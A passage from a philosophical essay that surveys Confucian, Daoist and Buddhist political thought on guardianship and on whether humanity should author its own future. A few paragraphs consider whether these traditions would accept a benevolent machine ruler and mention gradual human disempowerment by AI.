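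Huang begins with a time when everyone looked after himself and nobody looked after their common interests. Then someone came forward to work for everyone's benefit, with great effort and no private gain. The job was so unattractive that Yao and Shun were glad to hand it on. Later princes saw that they could keep the benefits and leave the harms to others, and they began to treat the world as a family estate to leave to their sons. Huang writes that in antiquity the people were the master of the house and the prince was the guest, and that these positions are now reversed. He concludes that the prince has become the greatest harm in the world, and that people would be better off providing for themselves without one.

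He wanted to bring back the office of prime minister, which the Ming founder had abolished, because a king's son may be a fool, whereas a prime minister can be chosen for his ability. He wanted law that served everyone and did not merely protect one family's hold on the throne. He also wanted the schools to judge public policy. Once a month the emperor would go to the Imperial Academy and sit among the students while its head told him frankly what he was doing wrong, and local magistrates would face the same criticism in their own districts.

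Jeong Do-jeon, the main architect of Korea's Confucian Chosŏn dynasty, which began in 1392, had gone further in one respect almost three centuries earlier. According to Herr's *Confucianism's Political Implications for the Contemporary World*, Jeong wanted the hereditary king to be only a symbolic head who chose a wise prime minister and left him to govern. Herr describes this ideal as trustee politics, in which rulers hold power on behalf of people who trust them. Jeong also proposed, against the interests of the rich, that the state take over all the land and divide it equally among the farmers.

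Chinese reformers at the end of the nineteenth century reprinted Huang as a native democrat, and his picture of the people as master of the house does sound democratic. But only scholars speak in his schools, and farmers have no vote. Huang objects to princes because they rule for themselves, so his objection would not apply to a prince who worked like Yao and took nothing. The most radical attack on monarchy in the Confucian tradition therefore does not rule out government by a good guardian.

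### The modern dispute

In *Against Political Equality*, the philosopher Tongdong Bai (2020) uses Abraham Lincoln's formula to argue that legitimate government for Mencius is of the people and for the people, but not by the people. The passages on feeding and teaching the people support "for the people". For "of the people", Bai cites 5A5, where Mencius says that Heaven gave Shun the throne and then that the people gave it to him. Bai compares the people to an owner who has someone else run the property. He admits that this is a thin sort of ownership, and the Hong Kong philosopher Joseph Chan, who wrote *Confucian Perfectionism*, thinks that early Confucians did not regard the people as owning the state at all. Bai replies that he and Chan agree on the substance, that the people are not the only or final source of political decisions.

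"Not by the people" has the firmest support in the texts. The old king nominates in 5A5, the ruler investigates in 1B7, and 1B8 gives the people no right to depose a ruler. Bai adds two sayings of Confucius from the *Analects*: the masses can be made to follow the Way but not to know it, and a person who holds no office should not plan its policies. Bai thinks that ordinary people can tell whether they are satisfied but mostly cannot tell which policies will satisfy them. He therefore proposes a hybrid in which popular voting registers satisfaction and people of proven ability and character hold much of the power. He also updates Mencius's division of labour by separating people who work for the public from people who work for themselves and those close to them. On this view, many scientists, doctors, financiers and teachers belong with the people who work with their muscles.

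Bai's argument depends on his claim that most people will never acquire sound political judgement. In 6B2 Mencius agrees that anyone can become a Yao or a Shun, and says that people fail because they do not act like one. Bai concedes that Mencius never explains why so few make the effort. Bai treats this as a fact of life that would persist even if the state provided good schooling, open information and time off for politics, including the holidays for political discussion that he suggests. No state has tried all of this properly, so the claim remains a guess. The claim also makes his case against self-rule instrumental, because he would have little left to object to if better schooling gave most people sound judgement. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would not make it depend on schooling.

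Daniel Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for many years, defends rule by merit but relies less on any one passage. In *The China Model*, he argues that a large modern state should choose its top leaders by examinations and their record in lower offices, while keeping elections at the local level. Chan is harder to classify. He thinks political authority is justified by its service to the people, as meritocrats do, but he also thinks the best relation between rulers and ruled includes the people's willing support, which elections can express. Bai regards Chan as a close ally, while Jin (2021), in *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy*, lists him among the democrats.

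Loubna El Amine's *Classical Confucian Political Thought* gives a bleaker reading, in which early Confucians wanted political order for its own sake and saw feeding and training the common people as a way to get it. In her account, rulers expect reverence and honesty from the people, not the full set of virtues that Confucius expected of his students. She notes that *Mencius* 7B14 puts the people, the altars and the ruler on a single scale, which suggests that they differ in degree, not kind. Xunzi, the third great early Confucian, compared the ruler to a boat and the people to the water that can carry or sink it, and she reads this as advice on how to stay in power. She also notes that Confucius and Mencius sometimes praised hegemons, strongmen who kept the peace without being especially virtuous.

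Yutang Jin answers most of this well. Early Confucians may have expected little virtue from peasants because peasants were poor and overworked, rather than because order required them to stay ignorant. They praised hegemons for being better than tyrants, but in the same texts criticised them for falling short of the sage kings. In 1B6 Mencius asks the king of Qi what a man should do if he leaves his wife and children with a friend while travelling and returns to find that the friend has let them go cold and hungry. The king says he should drop the friend. Mencius then asks what to do when a whole kingdom is badly governed, and the king looks around and changes the subject. It is hard to read this story only as a warning about stability, because the friend failed to look after the people in his care.

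Jin accepts that the early texts favour rule by an elite but thinks they still support elections. He argues from a distinction between ethics and politics, which he develops from the twentieth-century Confucians Mou Zongsan and Xu Fuguan. Confucians hold themselves to demanding standards, but they should not impose those standards on others before respecting the choices people make. The elite may therefore lead, but the people decide whether to follow. Jin calls this leadership democracy. Its elections are rather like the crowds going to Shun's court, except that they are held regularly and by ballot.

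Mou Zongsan was the most influential of the philosophers who rebuilt Confucianism in Hong Kong and Taiwan after 1949. In Mencius's story of Yao choosing Shun, a judgement of virtue settled who would rule. Mou argued that when the throne began to pass from father to son, China kept an excellent way of administering power but lost any real account of who should hold it. He wanted democratic institutions to supply one, and he held that even a person of the highest virtue who enters politics must accept its laws and limits. Angle builds on Mou. He thinks it is unstable to say, as Mencius does, that all people share the beginnings of virtue and then treat them as instruments for measuring a ruler's performance. He concludes that Confucians need protections for political participation so that everyone's perspective counts, though he does not demand an equal voice for all. A commenter replies that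 the early Confucians saw no tension here, because they never thought that a person's capacity for virtue gave him a claim to share in government. This is probably right as history, but Angle can grant it because his argument is about where their commitments lead.

Sungmoon Kim largely gives up trying to find democracy in the Confucian texts. According to Jin, Kim accepts that they offer few resources for political equality or popular sovereignty, and defends democracy directly for East Asian societies whose customs remain Confucian. Kim argues against the meritocrats that citizens now disagree about how to live, and that a virtuous elite is presumptuous to claim it knows better. Bai answers that people who overrate their own political judgement may be the presumptuous ones.

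Bai seems right that Mencius did not believe in government by the people, and Jin seems right that Mencius cared about the people for their own sake. The best Confucian argument for elections starts from Mencius's belief that the people's response is the test of a government. A state then needs a reliable way to learn that response, and waiting for people to emigrate, riot or stop singing is slow and leads to deaths. But this argument values voting only as a way to learn how people are doing, so a good guardian with perfect information about everyone's wellbeing would not need it. Angle's argument from each person's moral capacity and Mou's argument that virtue must accept limits go further, but both thinkers made these arguments with the experience of modern democracy to draw on.

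### Humanity beside Heaven and Earth

The debate so far is about one state and its people, but Confucians also had a view of what humanity contributes to the universe. Here they sound much more like believers in collective self-authorship. Confucius says in *Analects* 15.29 that human beings can broaden the Way, while the Way does not broaden human beings. On this view, the Way, meaning the right way to live and to order society, spreads only if people spread it.

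Chapter 22 of the *Zhongyong*, or *Doctrine of the Mean*, a short classic that tradition ascribes to Confucius's grandson, develops this idea in steps. A perfectly sincere person can fully develop their own nature. This lets them develop the nature of other people, and then that of things, and so help Heaven and Earth transform and nourish the world. The person then forms a triad with Heaven and Earth, as a partner in their work rather than Heaven's servant or subject.

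Xunzi, who lived in the third century BCE, takes a more practical view of Heaven. In his chapter on it, he says that its course is the same whether a sage or a tyrant rules. If people farm well and spend carefully, Heaven cannot make them poor, and if they pray for rain and it rains, it would have rained anyway. Heaven has its seasons, Earth its resources, and human beings their government, and this is how the three form a triad. People who neglect their own part and long for Heaven's are confused. Xunzi asks why anyone should exalt Heaven and brood on it when they could manage it and put it to use. Elsewhere he denies that human nature is good, and says that the sages made ritual and morality by deliberate effort, as a potter makes a pot out of clay. No other early Confucian comes so close to saying that human beings made their own world, an idea Vico put forward almost two thousand years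 later.

Confucianism can be read as giving humanity a part in shaping the world but reserving that part for a few people. Xunzi supports this reading fairly directly. In his ninth chapter, the gentleman, a person of cultivated character, forms a triad with Heaven and Earth and is father and mother to the people. In *Zhongyong* 22, only the most sincere person under Heaven can progress from developing their own nature to forming this triad. The *Analects* says that human beings can broaden the Way, but it also says that the masses can follow it without knowing it.

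Mencius and Xunzi both say that an ordinary person could become a sage, so birth excludes nobody from the role. In chapter 12 of the *Zhongyong*, the Way begins with husband and wife, and simple people can know it and practise it. A peasant household that mourns its dead properly and raises its children well is doing part of humanity's work, though it takes no part in deciding how the state should run.

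This reading overstates the role of authorship. Confucius said that he transmitted and did not innovate, and the *Zhongyong* describes people who bring out natures that Heaven has already given. This is closer to performing music than to composing it, since a performer can matter enormously but isn't expected to choose how the piece goes. Only Xunzi's sages create the order themselves, and they did so long ago, for everyone who came after. None of these writers imagines humanity choosing among several possible futures. They thought that the right order was already known, at least in outline, and that the difficulty lay in living up to it.

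### A sage and a machine

Mencius more or less describes what would happen if the good guardian were a human sage. In 7A13 (*Jin Xin I* on the Chinese Text Project, in Legge's translation), the people under a true king have "an air of deep contentment". They do not resent him even when he puts some of them to death, and when he benefits them they do not think of his merit. Every day they move towards what is good, "without knowing who makes them do so". Mencius thinks this is wonderful and compares the sage's influence to that of Heaven and Earth, though a modern reader may find it sinister.

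The people in the good guardian case did not choose their ruler, whereas Shun took the throne only after the people had turned to him. This difference matters to Mencius, who says that if Shun had moved into Yao's palace and put pressure on Yao's son, it would have been usurpation. Nothing suggests that ruling well afterwards would have changed this. But this condition applies only to how a sage comes to power. Once the people have accepted him, Mencius gives them no power to change their minds while he governs well, and he would see no reason for them to want it. Of the Confucians discussed here, Mou has the clearest objection, because he thinks virtue in politics requires limits that a sage whom no law can bind or remove has refused. Surveys would be needed to find out how many people in China today would side with Mencius and how many with Mou.

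Confucians might judge a machine guardian differently from a human ruler, but this is less clear than one might expect. Mencius defines humanity by moral feeling rather than biology. In 2A6 he says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that whoever lacks this feeling is not human. By that standard, a machine that truly cared about the child would have what matters most, unlike a cruel king. Xunzi ranks human beings above plants and animals because humans have a sense of what is right and can form communities. If a machine acquired both, he would have to reconsider its place. He also believes that people learn morality from outside, through long training in norms that others made. Engineers now try to give AI systems values in roughly this way, so Xunzi could find a well-trained machine less strange than Mencius would.

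For Xunzi, much would depend on whether the machine applied norms made by human sages or created new ones for people to live by. In the first case it would resemble a tireless official, and humanity would keep its place beside Heaven and Earth. In the second, it would have taken over the one part of the work that he thinks belongs to human beings.

Mencius's doubts about a machine ruler would come from how people become good. Confucians think that virtue grows from the love between parents and children, and a machine has no parents. More important, a sage king changes people by being what they could become. In 3A1 Mencius quotes Yan Hui, Confucius's favourite student, who asked, "What kind of man was Shun? What kind of man am I?" and concluded that anyone who makes the effort can be like Shun. Nobody could conclude this about a machine, which might feed people and teach them well but could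 not be an example of a human life at its best. This objection is partly about results, and a clever enough machine might answer it by showing everyone admirable people. But those people would not govern, and a permanent machine ruler would deny everyone what Bai's Mencius considers the fullest expression of compassion a person can achieve.

Human sages also die, and in the stories in 5A5 and 5A6 the nominee then has to wait while the people turn to him or to someone else. This happens again with each death, which is as close as Mencius comes to giving the people a recurring say, whereas a machine that never died would have to win them over only once.

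An AI system could win the people over without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are useful, and this looks uncomfortably like the accession of Shun. If people bring their disputes to a machine because its judgements are fairer, and officials consult it before the king, they are turning to it as the litigants and princes turned to Shun. Mencius could reply that seven years were too few for the people to know Yi, and that no machine has served for twenty-eight, as Shun did. But this reply only supports a longer trial, and gives him no reason to refuse the machine if the trial goes well.

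## Does Daoism reject any attempt to steer the world?

Mencius praised a king whose people grow better every day without knowing who is behind it. The Daoists admired a ruler who was even harder to notice, but unlike Mencius, they did not want him to teach people to be good. They thought the need for such teaching was a symptom of what had gone wrong with the world.

The most famous Daoist book is the *Daodejing*, about five thousand characters in eighty-one short chapters, much of it in rhyme. Tradition credits it to Laozi, the "Old Master", an elder contemporary of Confucius. Most scholars now think he is a legend, as Philip Ivanhoe notes in *Laozi*, his translation of the book, but the name is convenient for whoever wrote it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi*, sayings under his name probably began to appear in writing in the later fifth century BCE, and the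 book reached a fairly stable form by the middle of the third. Its writers lived among warring states and blamed the wars on the greed of rulers.

### Acting without forcing

Laozi's view of politics rests on two ideas, one of which is ziran, or "self-so". It refers to what things and people are or do of themselves, without anyone making them. In chapter 25, people model themselves on the earth, the earth on Heaven, Heaven on the Way, and the Way on what is self-so. The Way here is the source of everything and the pattern everything follows, so Laozi recognises no higher standard than ziran.

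Someone who respects ziran acts through wu wei, or "nonaction", which means acting without forcing, grasping or self-serving desire. A sage can still work hard, and in chapters 30 and 31 of the Daodejing he can even fight if he has no choice. He would not start a war of conquest, because he does not want the things conquerors seek.

In chapter 29 Laozi applies this to the world as a whole, calling it a "spiritual vessel", a sacred object that nobody can put to use. "Those who use it ruin it", he says, and those who grab hold of it lose it. He adds that things sometimes lead and sometimes follow, and are sometimes strong and sometimes weak. His point is presumably that a ruler who plans for everything to move one way works against much of the world at any given time. Chapter 60 compares ruling a great state to cooking a small fish, which falls apart if the cook keeps handling it.

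Chapter 57 of the Daodejing says that the more prohibitions there are, the poorer the people become, and the clearer the laws, the more thieves there are. So the sage says, "I do nothing and the people transform themselves". When he keeps still, they correct themselves, and when he leaves their business alone, they prosper.

Laozi accepts a kind of steering, towards a condition in which nobody wants very much. In chapter 64 he advises dealing with things before they come to be, since a huge tree grows from a sprout and a journey of a thousand leagues begins with one step. His sages support all creatures in their natural condition and never dare to force them, but they act early, while a small effort is still enough. In chapter 37 the speaker goes further. If some people still "desire to act" after they have transformed themselves, he will press them down with the weight of "nameless unhewn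 wood", an image for simplicity and freedom from desire.

### The ruler nobody notices

Chapter 17 of the Daodejing ranks rulers. The best is a shadowy presence, followed by one whom people love and praise, one whom they fear, and one whom they revile. By this ranking, Mencius's hero Shun comes second, since singers praised him before he took the throne. When the best ruler has finished his work, the people all say, "This is just how we are", where "just how" translates ziran.

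The people are right about their own lives if the ruler merely kept out of their way, but mistaken if he arranged everything and concealed his role. Flavel and Hall (2020) lean towards the second reading in *State Maternalism*. Their sage tends to do what is best for people, with or without their agreement or knowledge, and his method relies on some concealment. Flavel and Hall cite chapter 49 of the *Daodejing*, where sages take the people's hearts as their own but also regard the people as children. They call this maternalism, meaning that the ruler feeds and watches over people without ordering them about.

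Roger Ames held that Daoist politics is essentially anarchism, because the ruler only coordinates what people do spontaneously. Flavel and Hall answer that Laozi takes a single central ruler for granted. Alex Feldt replied to Ames that nobody can rule without being able to force people when necessary, and that Laozi's ruler can leave the forcing to his ministers. Flavel and Hall answer that Laozi recommends the paradox of a ruler who forces no one, and that no chapter shows ministers doing the forcing for him. They seem right on both counts, though chapter 37 is awkward for them because it describes pressing people down with simplicity, which is not quite leaving them alone.

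Laozi's reason for objecting to force matters for collective self-authorship. Flavel and Hall think that he rejects force because it fails to produce stable rule, and not necessarily to protect anyone's autonomy. If so, he values people's freedom from interference as a means to stable rule, and his objection would not apply to a method of control that worked.

### Ignorance and the small state

The worry is sharper in chapter 65, where Laozi says that the ancient masters of the Way used it to keep people in the dark, because "the people are hard to govern because they know too much." On a charitable reading, the knowledge he distrusts is the cunning that comes from desire. He says in chapter 20 that he himself has "the mind of a fool", so he may be wishing for the people a condition he values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a reading of this kind but allows that he may simply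 have meant that ignorant people are easier to control. The charitable reading explains chapter 20 well but does much less to explain the remark that knowledge makes people hard to govern, which is a ruler's complaint.

Later thinkers did apply Laozi's ideas to techniques of control. Han Feizi, a theorist of state power in the third century BCE, also told rulers not to reveal their standards or desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Chinese political thought, he wanted to stop ministers from pandering to the ruler and had no deeper objection to standards.

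In chapter 80 Laozi describes his ideal state, which is small and has few people. They have labour-saving tools, boats, carts and weapons but use none of them, and they keep records by knotting cords instead of writing. They enjoy their food, clothes and houses. They can hear the neighbouring state's dogs and chickens, yet they grow old and die without ever going there. Steavu (2014) observes in *Cosmogony and the Origin of Inequality* that these people are so free of rivalry that they are not curious about their neighbours.

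Ivanhoe translates several of the lines as instructions to "make sure" that people never use the tools and that they go back to the knotted cord, which implies that somebody is in charge of keeping life simple. This counts against reading the passage as a picture of contentment, in which the tools lie idle because nobody wants what they would bring. Such a community might run its own affairs very well, but it could not help decide humanity's future because it would never meet the rest of humanity.

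Two early commentators disagreed about whether most people will always need a sage. One commentary, probably from the second century CE, is attributed to Heshang Gong, a legendary master. According to it, people receive unequal shares of qi, the vital energy that makes up the universe. A few sages receive a perfect share and are calm by nature, while desire drives everyone else to some degree. Sages should therefore guide the rest, by example and by policies that restrain desire. Wang Bi, who died in 249, thought that people differ in capacities, such as how long they can live, but share one nature. A sage has fully realised that nature, and other people could do the same.

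Heshang Gong reads the Laozi as making guardianship permanent, because people are born sages and cannot become them. Wang Bi's reading lets people outgrow guardianship in principle, but it still leaves them little to decide, since everyone has the same nature and the task is to return to it. Heshang Gong's commentary was the leading guide to the book for most of a millennium, while Wang Bi's has strongly influenced modern interpreters. Modern readers who find the Laozi egalitarian may owe some of that impression to Wang Bi.

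### Killing with kindness

The second great Daoist book, the *Zhuangzi*, is named after a fourth-century BCE philosopher who had little interest in advising rulers. In one story, a traveller asks a nameless man how to rule the world, and the man tells him to go away. When the traveller persists, the man says that the world will be in order if you follow things as they are, without selfish bias.

The book's core chapters end with the story of Hundun, whose name means something like chaos. The rulers of the southern and northern seas often met in the territory of Hundun, the ruler of the centre, who always treated them generously. They noticed that everyone else has seven openings for seeing, hearing, eating and breathing, while Hundun had none. To repay him, they bored one opening in him each day, and on the seventh day he died.

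The two friends act out of gratitude, not greed or cruelty, and carry out their plan patiently. Their mistake is assuming that what is good for them is good for Hundun. The story goes further than most of Laozi's warnings, which concern rulers who want something for themselves. It also counts against Confucian benevolent government, which aims to improve people. Elsewhere in the *Zhuangzi*, a hermit tells a visitor that the sage king Yao has already branded the visitor's face with benevolence and cut off his nose with right and wrong.

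A defender of guardianship can reply that Hundun's friends were ignorant, and that a good guardian would have known enough to leave him alone. Zhuangzi would probably doubt that any guardian knows enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees a central argument in the *Zhuangzi* against accepting any one perspective as finally correct. Someone who accepts that argument will object to the premise of the good guardian case, that the guardian's subjects live as well as people who govern themselves, because it is unclear from whose perspective this is true. But the same doubt applies to people's plans for themselves. If humanity redesigned its own minds to improve them, it might harm itself the way Hundun's friends harmed him.

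### Bao Jingyan's case against rulers

Bao Jingyan, who lived sometime between the late third century and 400 CE, wanted no rulers. Historians know very little about him. According to the encyclopedia article *Bao Jingyan*, his essay survives in a book by another Daoist, Ge Hong, who set out to refute it.

In *Neither Lord Nor Subject*, Bao starts with the Confucian claim that Heaven gave birth to the people and then set rulers over them. He asks how Heaven could have said so, and suspects that interested parties are using Heaven as a pretext. In his account, the weak submitted to the strong who oppressed them, the innocent served the cunning who tricked them, and Heaven had nothing to do with it.

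Bao then compares people who labour to feed officials with trees and animals that humans use. A cinnamon tree does not want its bark stripped, he says, a pheasant does not want to lose its feathers, and an ox takes no pleasure in the yoke. In the earliest times, by his account, there were no lords or subjects. People dug wells, ploughed, and worked from sunrise to sunset, and without roads or boats they could not form armies or seize one another's property.

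Bao's last argument is that if the tyrant Zhou, the Shang king whose killing Mencius defended, had remained a commoner, he could never have roasted his victims or massacred his advisers, however cruel he was by nature. Huang Zongxi made a similar complaint about princes more than a thousand years later, but he still wanted a better prince rather than none.

Bao's history is fanciful, with phoenixes nesting under the eaves and dragons playing in the garden pond. His argument about tyrants is much better, but like Huang's, it does not apply to a good guardian. His argument about the ox is harder for such a guardian to escape, because an owner can feed an ox well and treat it kindly while it still bears a yoke it would not have chosen. Here Bao comes closer than Mencius or Laozi to objecting to subjection itself. But he wants a life in which nobody schemes or seeks power, and he does not describe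 people deciding anything together.

Calling him an anarchist, as many modern writers do, can therefore mislead. Steavu argues that anarchism belongs to nineteenth-century Europe. He also argues that most of the Chinese writers now called anarchists were disappointed members of the ruling elite, often with a Confucian education, who lived centuries apart and hardly knew of one another. He prefers to place them in a worldwide history of utopias.

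### Living of themselves

Daoism offers a serious objection to collective self-authorship. By the standard of chapter 29 of the *Daodejing*, it is an attempt to take hold of the world and do something with it, and it hardly matters that billions of people would be doing so together. The wish to choose the future may itself be one of the ambitions Laozi wanted people to lose. In the *Zhuangzi*, a dying man named Zilai imagines a lump of metal that leaps up in the furnace and insists on becoming a famous sword. He says any smith would think the metal ill-omened, and whatever shapes the world would think the same of a man who insisted on always being a man.

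But Zilai is talking about death, which comes to everyone. His acceptance of it doesn't give people a reason to accept whatever a ruler wants to make of them, because in his metaphor the ruler is also a piece of metal in the furnace.

The objection applies at least as strongly to a guardian who plans. In the good guardian case, the future that people made for themselves did not come from a single plan, so it is closer to ziran than the future the guardian arranged, and a Daoist has a reason to prefer it. This is an odd reason for a believer in self-authorship to welcome, because it favors humanity's future on the grounds that humanity never carried out a plan.

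This reply fails against a guardian who hardly does anything. Laozi's sage has no mandate from the people, and they cannot remove a ruler they barely know exists. Laozi would still prefer him to a self-governing people that kept passing laws. If the guardian in the test case consults people and wins their praise, Laozi might rank it second best and advise it to be less conspicuous. Zhuangzi would doubt that it knew what was good for anyone, and Bao would want no guardian at all.

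Nonaction also does not mean standing aside while machines take over. Competition and the pursuit of gain would drive the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it might seem to happen of itself because no ruler would need to plan it. Laozi blames both for disorder. In chapter 3 he tells rulers to stop honouring the worthy and prizing rare goods, so that people will stop competing and stealing.

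It is harder to say whether living "of themselves" is a version of self-authorship or a rival to it. Both ideas oppose one party shaping everybody else. Language is perhaps the best example of what they have in common. Nobody planned English grammar, yet it belongs to its speakers, who might lose something if an academy took control of it, even if the grammar improved. But an author chooses among possibilities, and ziran involves no such choice. Ivanhoe's essay on virtue in the *Daodejing* contrasts the Daoist's authenticity with Jean-Paul Sartre's, in which people forge themselves through free acts of will. The Daoist instead lets an unreflective nature do its work. Since collective self-authorship requires humanity to decide, ziran is better understood as a rival to it, though both oppose a guardian who arranges everything.

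Ziran, or being "so of itself", may have a better claim than freedom from force to being valued for its own sake in Daoist thought. Laozi often recommends nonaction for its results, including a long and secure reign. But in chapter 25 of the Daodejing, even the Way follows ziran, and he does not say what ziran is good for.

### Calm about machines, worried about autonomy

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, writes in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that there has been much less panic in China than in the West about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. She offers three reasons. The first is that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put human beings at the top of the universe. In these traditions, people have always lived beside beings that surpass them in some ways, and since Daoist lore is full of immortals, a digital mind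 could be one more kind of super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI systems as possible companions or friends. The second reason is the influence of the *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic that treats constant change as normal. The third is that these traditions stress self-cultivation, so philosophers look for the problem in human beings, who cannot make a morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves.

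Song also reports that many of the same philosophers are deeply concerned about people losing autonomy and free will to data manipulation and automation, and about human life losing its purpose. Some worry about people's eagerness to tinker with the human genome.

Philosophers who never shared Yudkowsky's wish for humans to be the main characters can object to losing control of their own choices without contradiction. But the autonomy in Song's report seems to be mostly individual, and she does not say that the philosophers want humanity to direct its history.

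Her explanation deserves only modest weight. She is summarising the views of scholars, most of them trained in these traditions, whereas surveys have measured the Chinese public's attitudes directly. She also says that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in industrialising China, which makes it less likely that the old teachings explain a national mood. Some of the calm also had a simpler source, since many of the philosophers did not believe that machines would ever be more intelligent than people, a view that has become much harder to hold.

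Song writes that AI is not a "natural" development, so people who value the unity of humanity and nature should guide it and sometimes suppress it. Many philosophers in China, Song adds, have been calling for this.

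## Can a tradition that denies the self value self-determination?

The Buddha, who taught in northern India in about the fifth century BCE, held that no lasting, independent self stands behind a person's changing body and mind. Buddhists call this teaching non-self, and it seems to leave no self that could author its own life. Yet Buddhist scriptures include a story in which people choose their first king, and another in which the survivors of a massacre agree to live differently. Modern Buddhist politicians have found much in these scriptures to support democracy.

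### The chariot

The best-known explanation of non-self comes from a dialogue about two thousand years old between a monk, Nagasena, and Milinda, a Greek king who ruled in north-west India. Nagasena asks whether the chariot Milinda arrived in is its pole, its axle or its wheels. The king says no each time, and also denies that the chariot is something separate from these parts. He concludes that "chariot" is a name people use when the parts are there. Nagasena answers that his own name works the same way. A person consists of a body, feelings, perceptions, volitions and consciousness, all changing, and nothing else owns them.

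Later scholars turned this into a general theory. On the standard view of the Abhidharma, the systematic branch of early Buddhist thought, no wholes are ultimately real. Carpenter (2016) explains that wherever people find many things united into one, a mind has added the unity by interpreting the world.

Buddhists could still call it true that the king has a chariot, because they distinguished conventional truth, which concerns the things people pick out for their own purposes, from ultimate truth, which concerns reality as it is apart from anyone's concepts. *Buddhist Reductionism and Free Will* (Repetti, 2012) recounts the philosopher Mark Siderits's example of a lectern. If only quanta are ultimately real, a complete list of what exists will contain no lecterns, but the concept of a lectern is still useful to a speaker who needs somewhere to put her notes.

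### Clinging to authorship

An argument against collective self-authorship follows from this. An author owns the result of the author's choices. But neither a single person nor humanity as a whole contains a lasting owner, so a guardian who arranges the future takes nothing from anybody. On this view, feeling robbed is a symptom of the confusion that Buddhism aims to cure.

Cummiskey (2020), in *Ego-less Agency*, explains how the confusion arises, using the Buddha's account of how suffering begins. People are ignorant of how things are, and they feel pleasure and pain. These feelings produce desire and aversion, which grow into a habit of regarding things as "me and mine", and this habit builds up a person's sense of self. Speaking of "our future" could be the same habit on the scale of a species. Cummiskey argues that non-self is incompatible with Kant's idea of autonomy, which he takes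 to require a self that stands above its desires and governs them. A Buddhist could make a similar argument about the value Kant places on self-esteem in his essay on history.

If humanity cannot decide anything because it is only a collection of people, then by the same reasoning a woman cannot decide to marry, because she is only a collection of feelings, perceptions and volitions. The guardian cannot decide anything either, because it is also made up of parts. Persons, peoples and guardians are all conventional entities, so the doctrine of non-self gives no reason to prefer that one of them, rather than another, decide the future.

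This makes humanity like the individual in only one respect. Conventional names are useful when the parts work together, and a person's parts do so much more closely than humanity's do. Milinda could ride in his chariot only because its parts were joined. Similarly, "humanity decided" may be true much less often than "she decided". But that is a practical problem of coordination, which someone who believed firmly in the self would also face.

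### Who acts?

The Buddha rejected the claim that nobody acts. In the *Attakārī Sutta*, a short discourse, a brahmin (a member of the priestly class) tells him, "There is no self-doer, there is no other-doer." The Buddha replies that he has never heard of such a doctrine, and asks how someone who walks forward and back by himself could hold it. Under further questioning, the brahmin agrees that one can plainly see beings initiate actions, and he gives the same answer about exertion, effort, steadfastness, persistence and endeavouring. In his notes to the Access to Insight translation, the translator K. Nizamis comments that some readers might have expected the Buddha to approve of the brahmin's view. Nizamis thinks the text shows that one can speak of a responsible person who intends and completes actions without supposing that the person has a permanent core.

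Another translation, *The Self-doer*, has the brahmin deny "self-doing" instead of a "self-doer", which might suggest that the Buddha was defending only the reality of actions. But in that version too he goes on to ask about beings who instigate actions, so the choice of word makes little difference. The Buddha affirms that people act and that others act but, more importantly here, he does not say that it is better for people to do a thing than to have it done for them.

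Modern philosophers disagree about how much agency is possible without a self. Charles Goodman thinks very little is. According to Repetti's *Buddhist Hard Determinism* (2012), Goodman argues that if impersonal causes determine all behaviour and there is no self, there can be no responsible agent. He reads Buddhist ethics as a form of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. If this reading is right, a Buddhist would have to be indifferent between two futures with equally good results, unless self-government counted as a good result.

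Siderits (2008) explores a way to keep both freedom and determinism. It is true in the vocabulary people use for persons that persons act freely, while in the vocabulary for the parts that make them up, it is true that causes determine what the parts do. The two claims seem to conflict only when someone mixes the vocabularies. Siderits offers this as a view that a Buddhist could hold, without endorsing it. Repetti objects that philosophers want to know whether both claims are true without qualification, and that assigning each to its own vocabulary avoids the question. He also worries that if unconscious events in the brain fully account for a choice, the choice itself has no effect. For collective self-authorship, Siderits's approach would at least make "the people chose this law" as true as "she chose this house".

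Karin Meyers disagrees with Goodman more directly. In *Mental Freedom and Freedom of the Loving Heart* (Meyers, 2020), she argues that non-self rules out a substantial or enduring agent but not agency or responsibility. Buddhist texts, she says, focus less on who deserves blame for the past than on what a person can do to become free from suffering. This focus explains why Śāntideva, an Indian monk of about the eighth century, tells his readers to regard other people's bad conduct as the product of impersonal causes but their own as their own doing. As a practice, this makes people less angry and more careful, though a metaphysician might object that both views cannot be right.

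Meyers's reading fits the brahmin's conversation with the Buddha better than Goodman's does. It also challenges the ideal of self-authorship more, because she adds that Buddhists care whether a person's reasons for acting lead to freedom from suffering, not whether those reasons are ultimately the person's own. She mentions the fourth-century scholar Asaṅga, who thought that the potential for liberation comes from outside the ordinary defiled mind, through the Buddha's speech. Someone who agrees with him has no grounds to object to a guardian merely because its reasons come from outside. This is a stronger Buddhist objection to the final value of self-authorship than non-self is, because someone can accept that people act and still deny that the source of their reasons matters.

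### A king paid in rice

Buddhist political thought starts from much more ordinary concerns. In the Aggañña Sutta, the Buddha talks to two men from brahmin families who want to become monks. Other brahmins have abused them for joining people of low birth, and say that only brahmins came from the mouth of the god Brahmā. The Buddha answers with a story about how the social classes began, which the Pali Text Society's *Aggañña Suttantaṃ* gives in full.

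At first, luminous beings float through the air and feed on joy. One greedy being tastes the earth, others copy it, and they all grow solid and lose their light. Later they live on rice that has no husk and grows back overnight. Then a lazy being gathers supper and breakfast in one trip. A second gathers enough for two days, a third for four and a fourth for eight. Once they hoard, the rice grows husks and stops growing back, so they meet and divide the fields. Soon somebody steals from a neighbour's plot. The others warn him, and after the third offence some of them beat him.

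They meet again and decide to appoint someone who will show anger when it is justified and censure or banish those who deserve it. In return, they will give him a share of their rice. They approach the most handsome and capable among them, and he agrees. The Buddha says that this man's title, Mahāsammata, means "chosen by the whole people", and that the nobles came from the same beings as everybody else.

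The people in this story invent the office of king, define its duties, set the pay and choose who will hold it. No god appoints the king, which Bao Jingyan would have liked. Nothing in the Mencius goes as far, since there Heaven and the old king act first and the people only respond.

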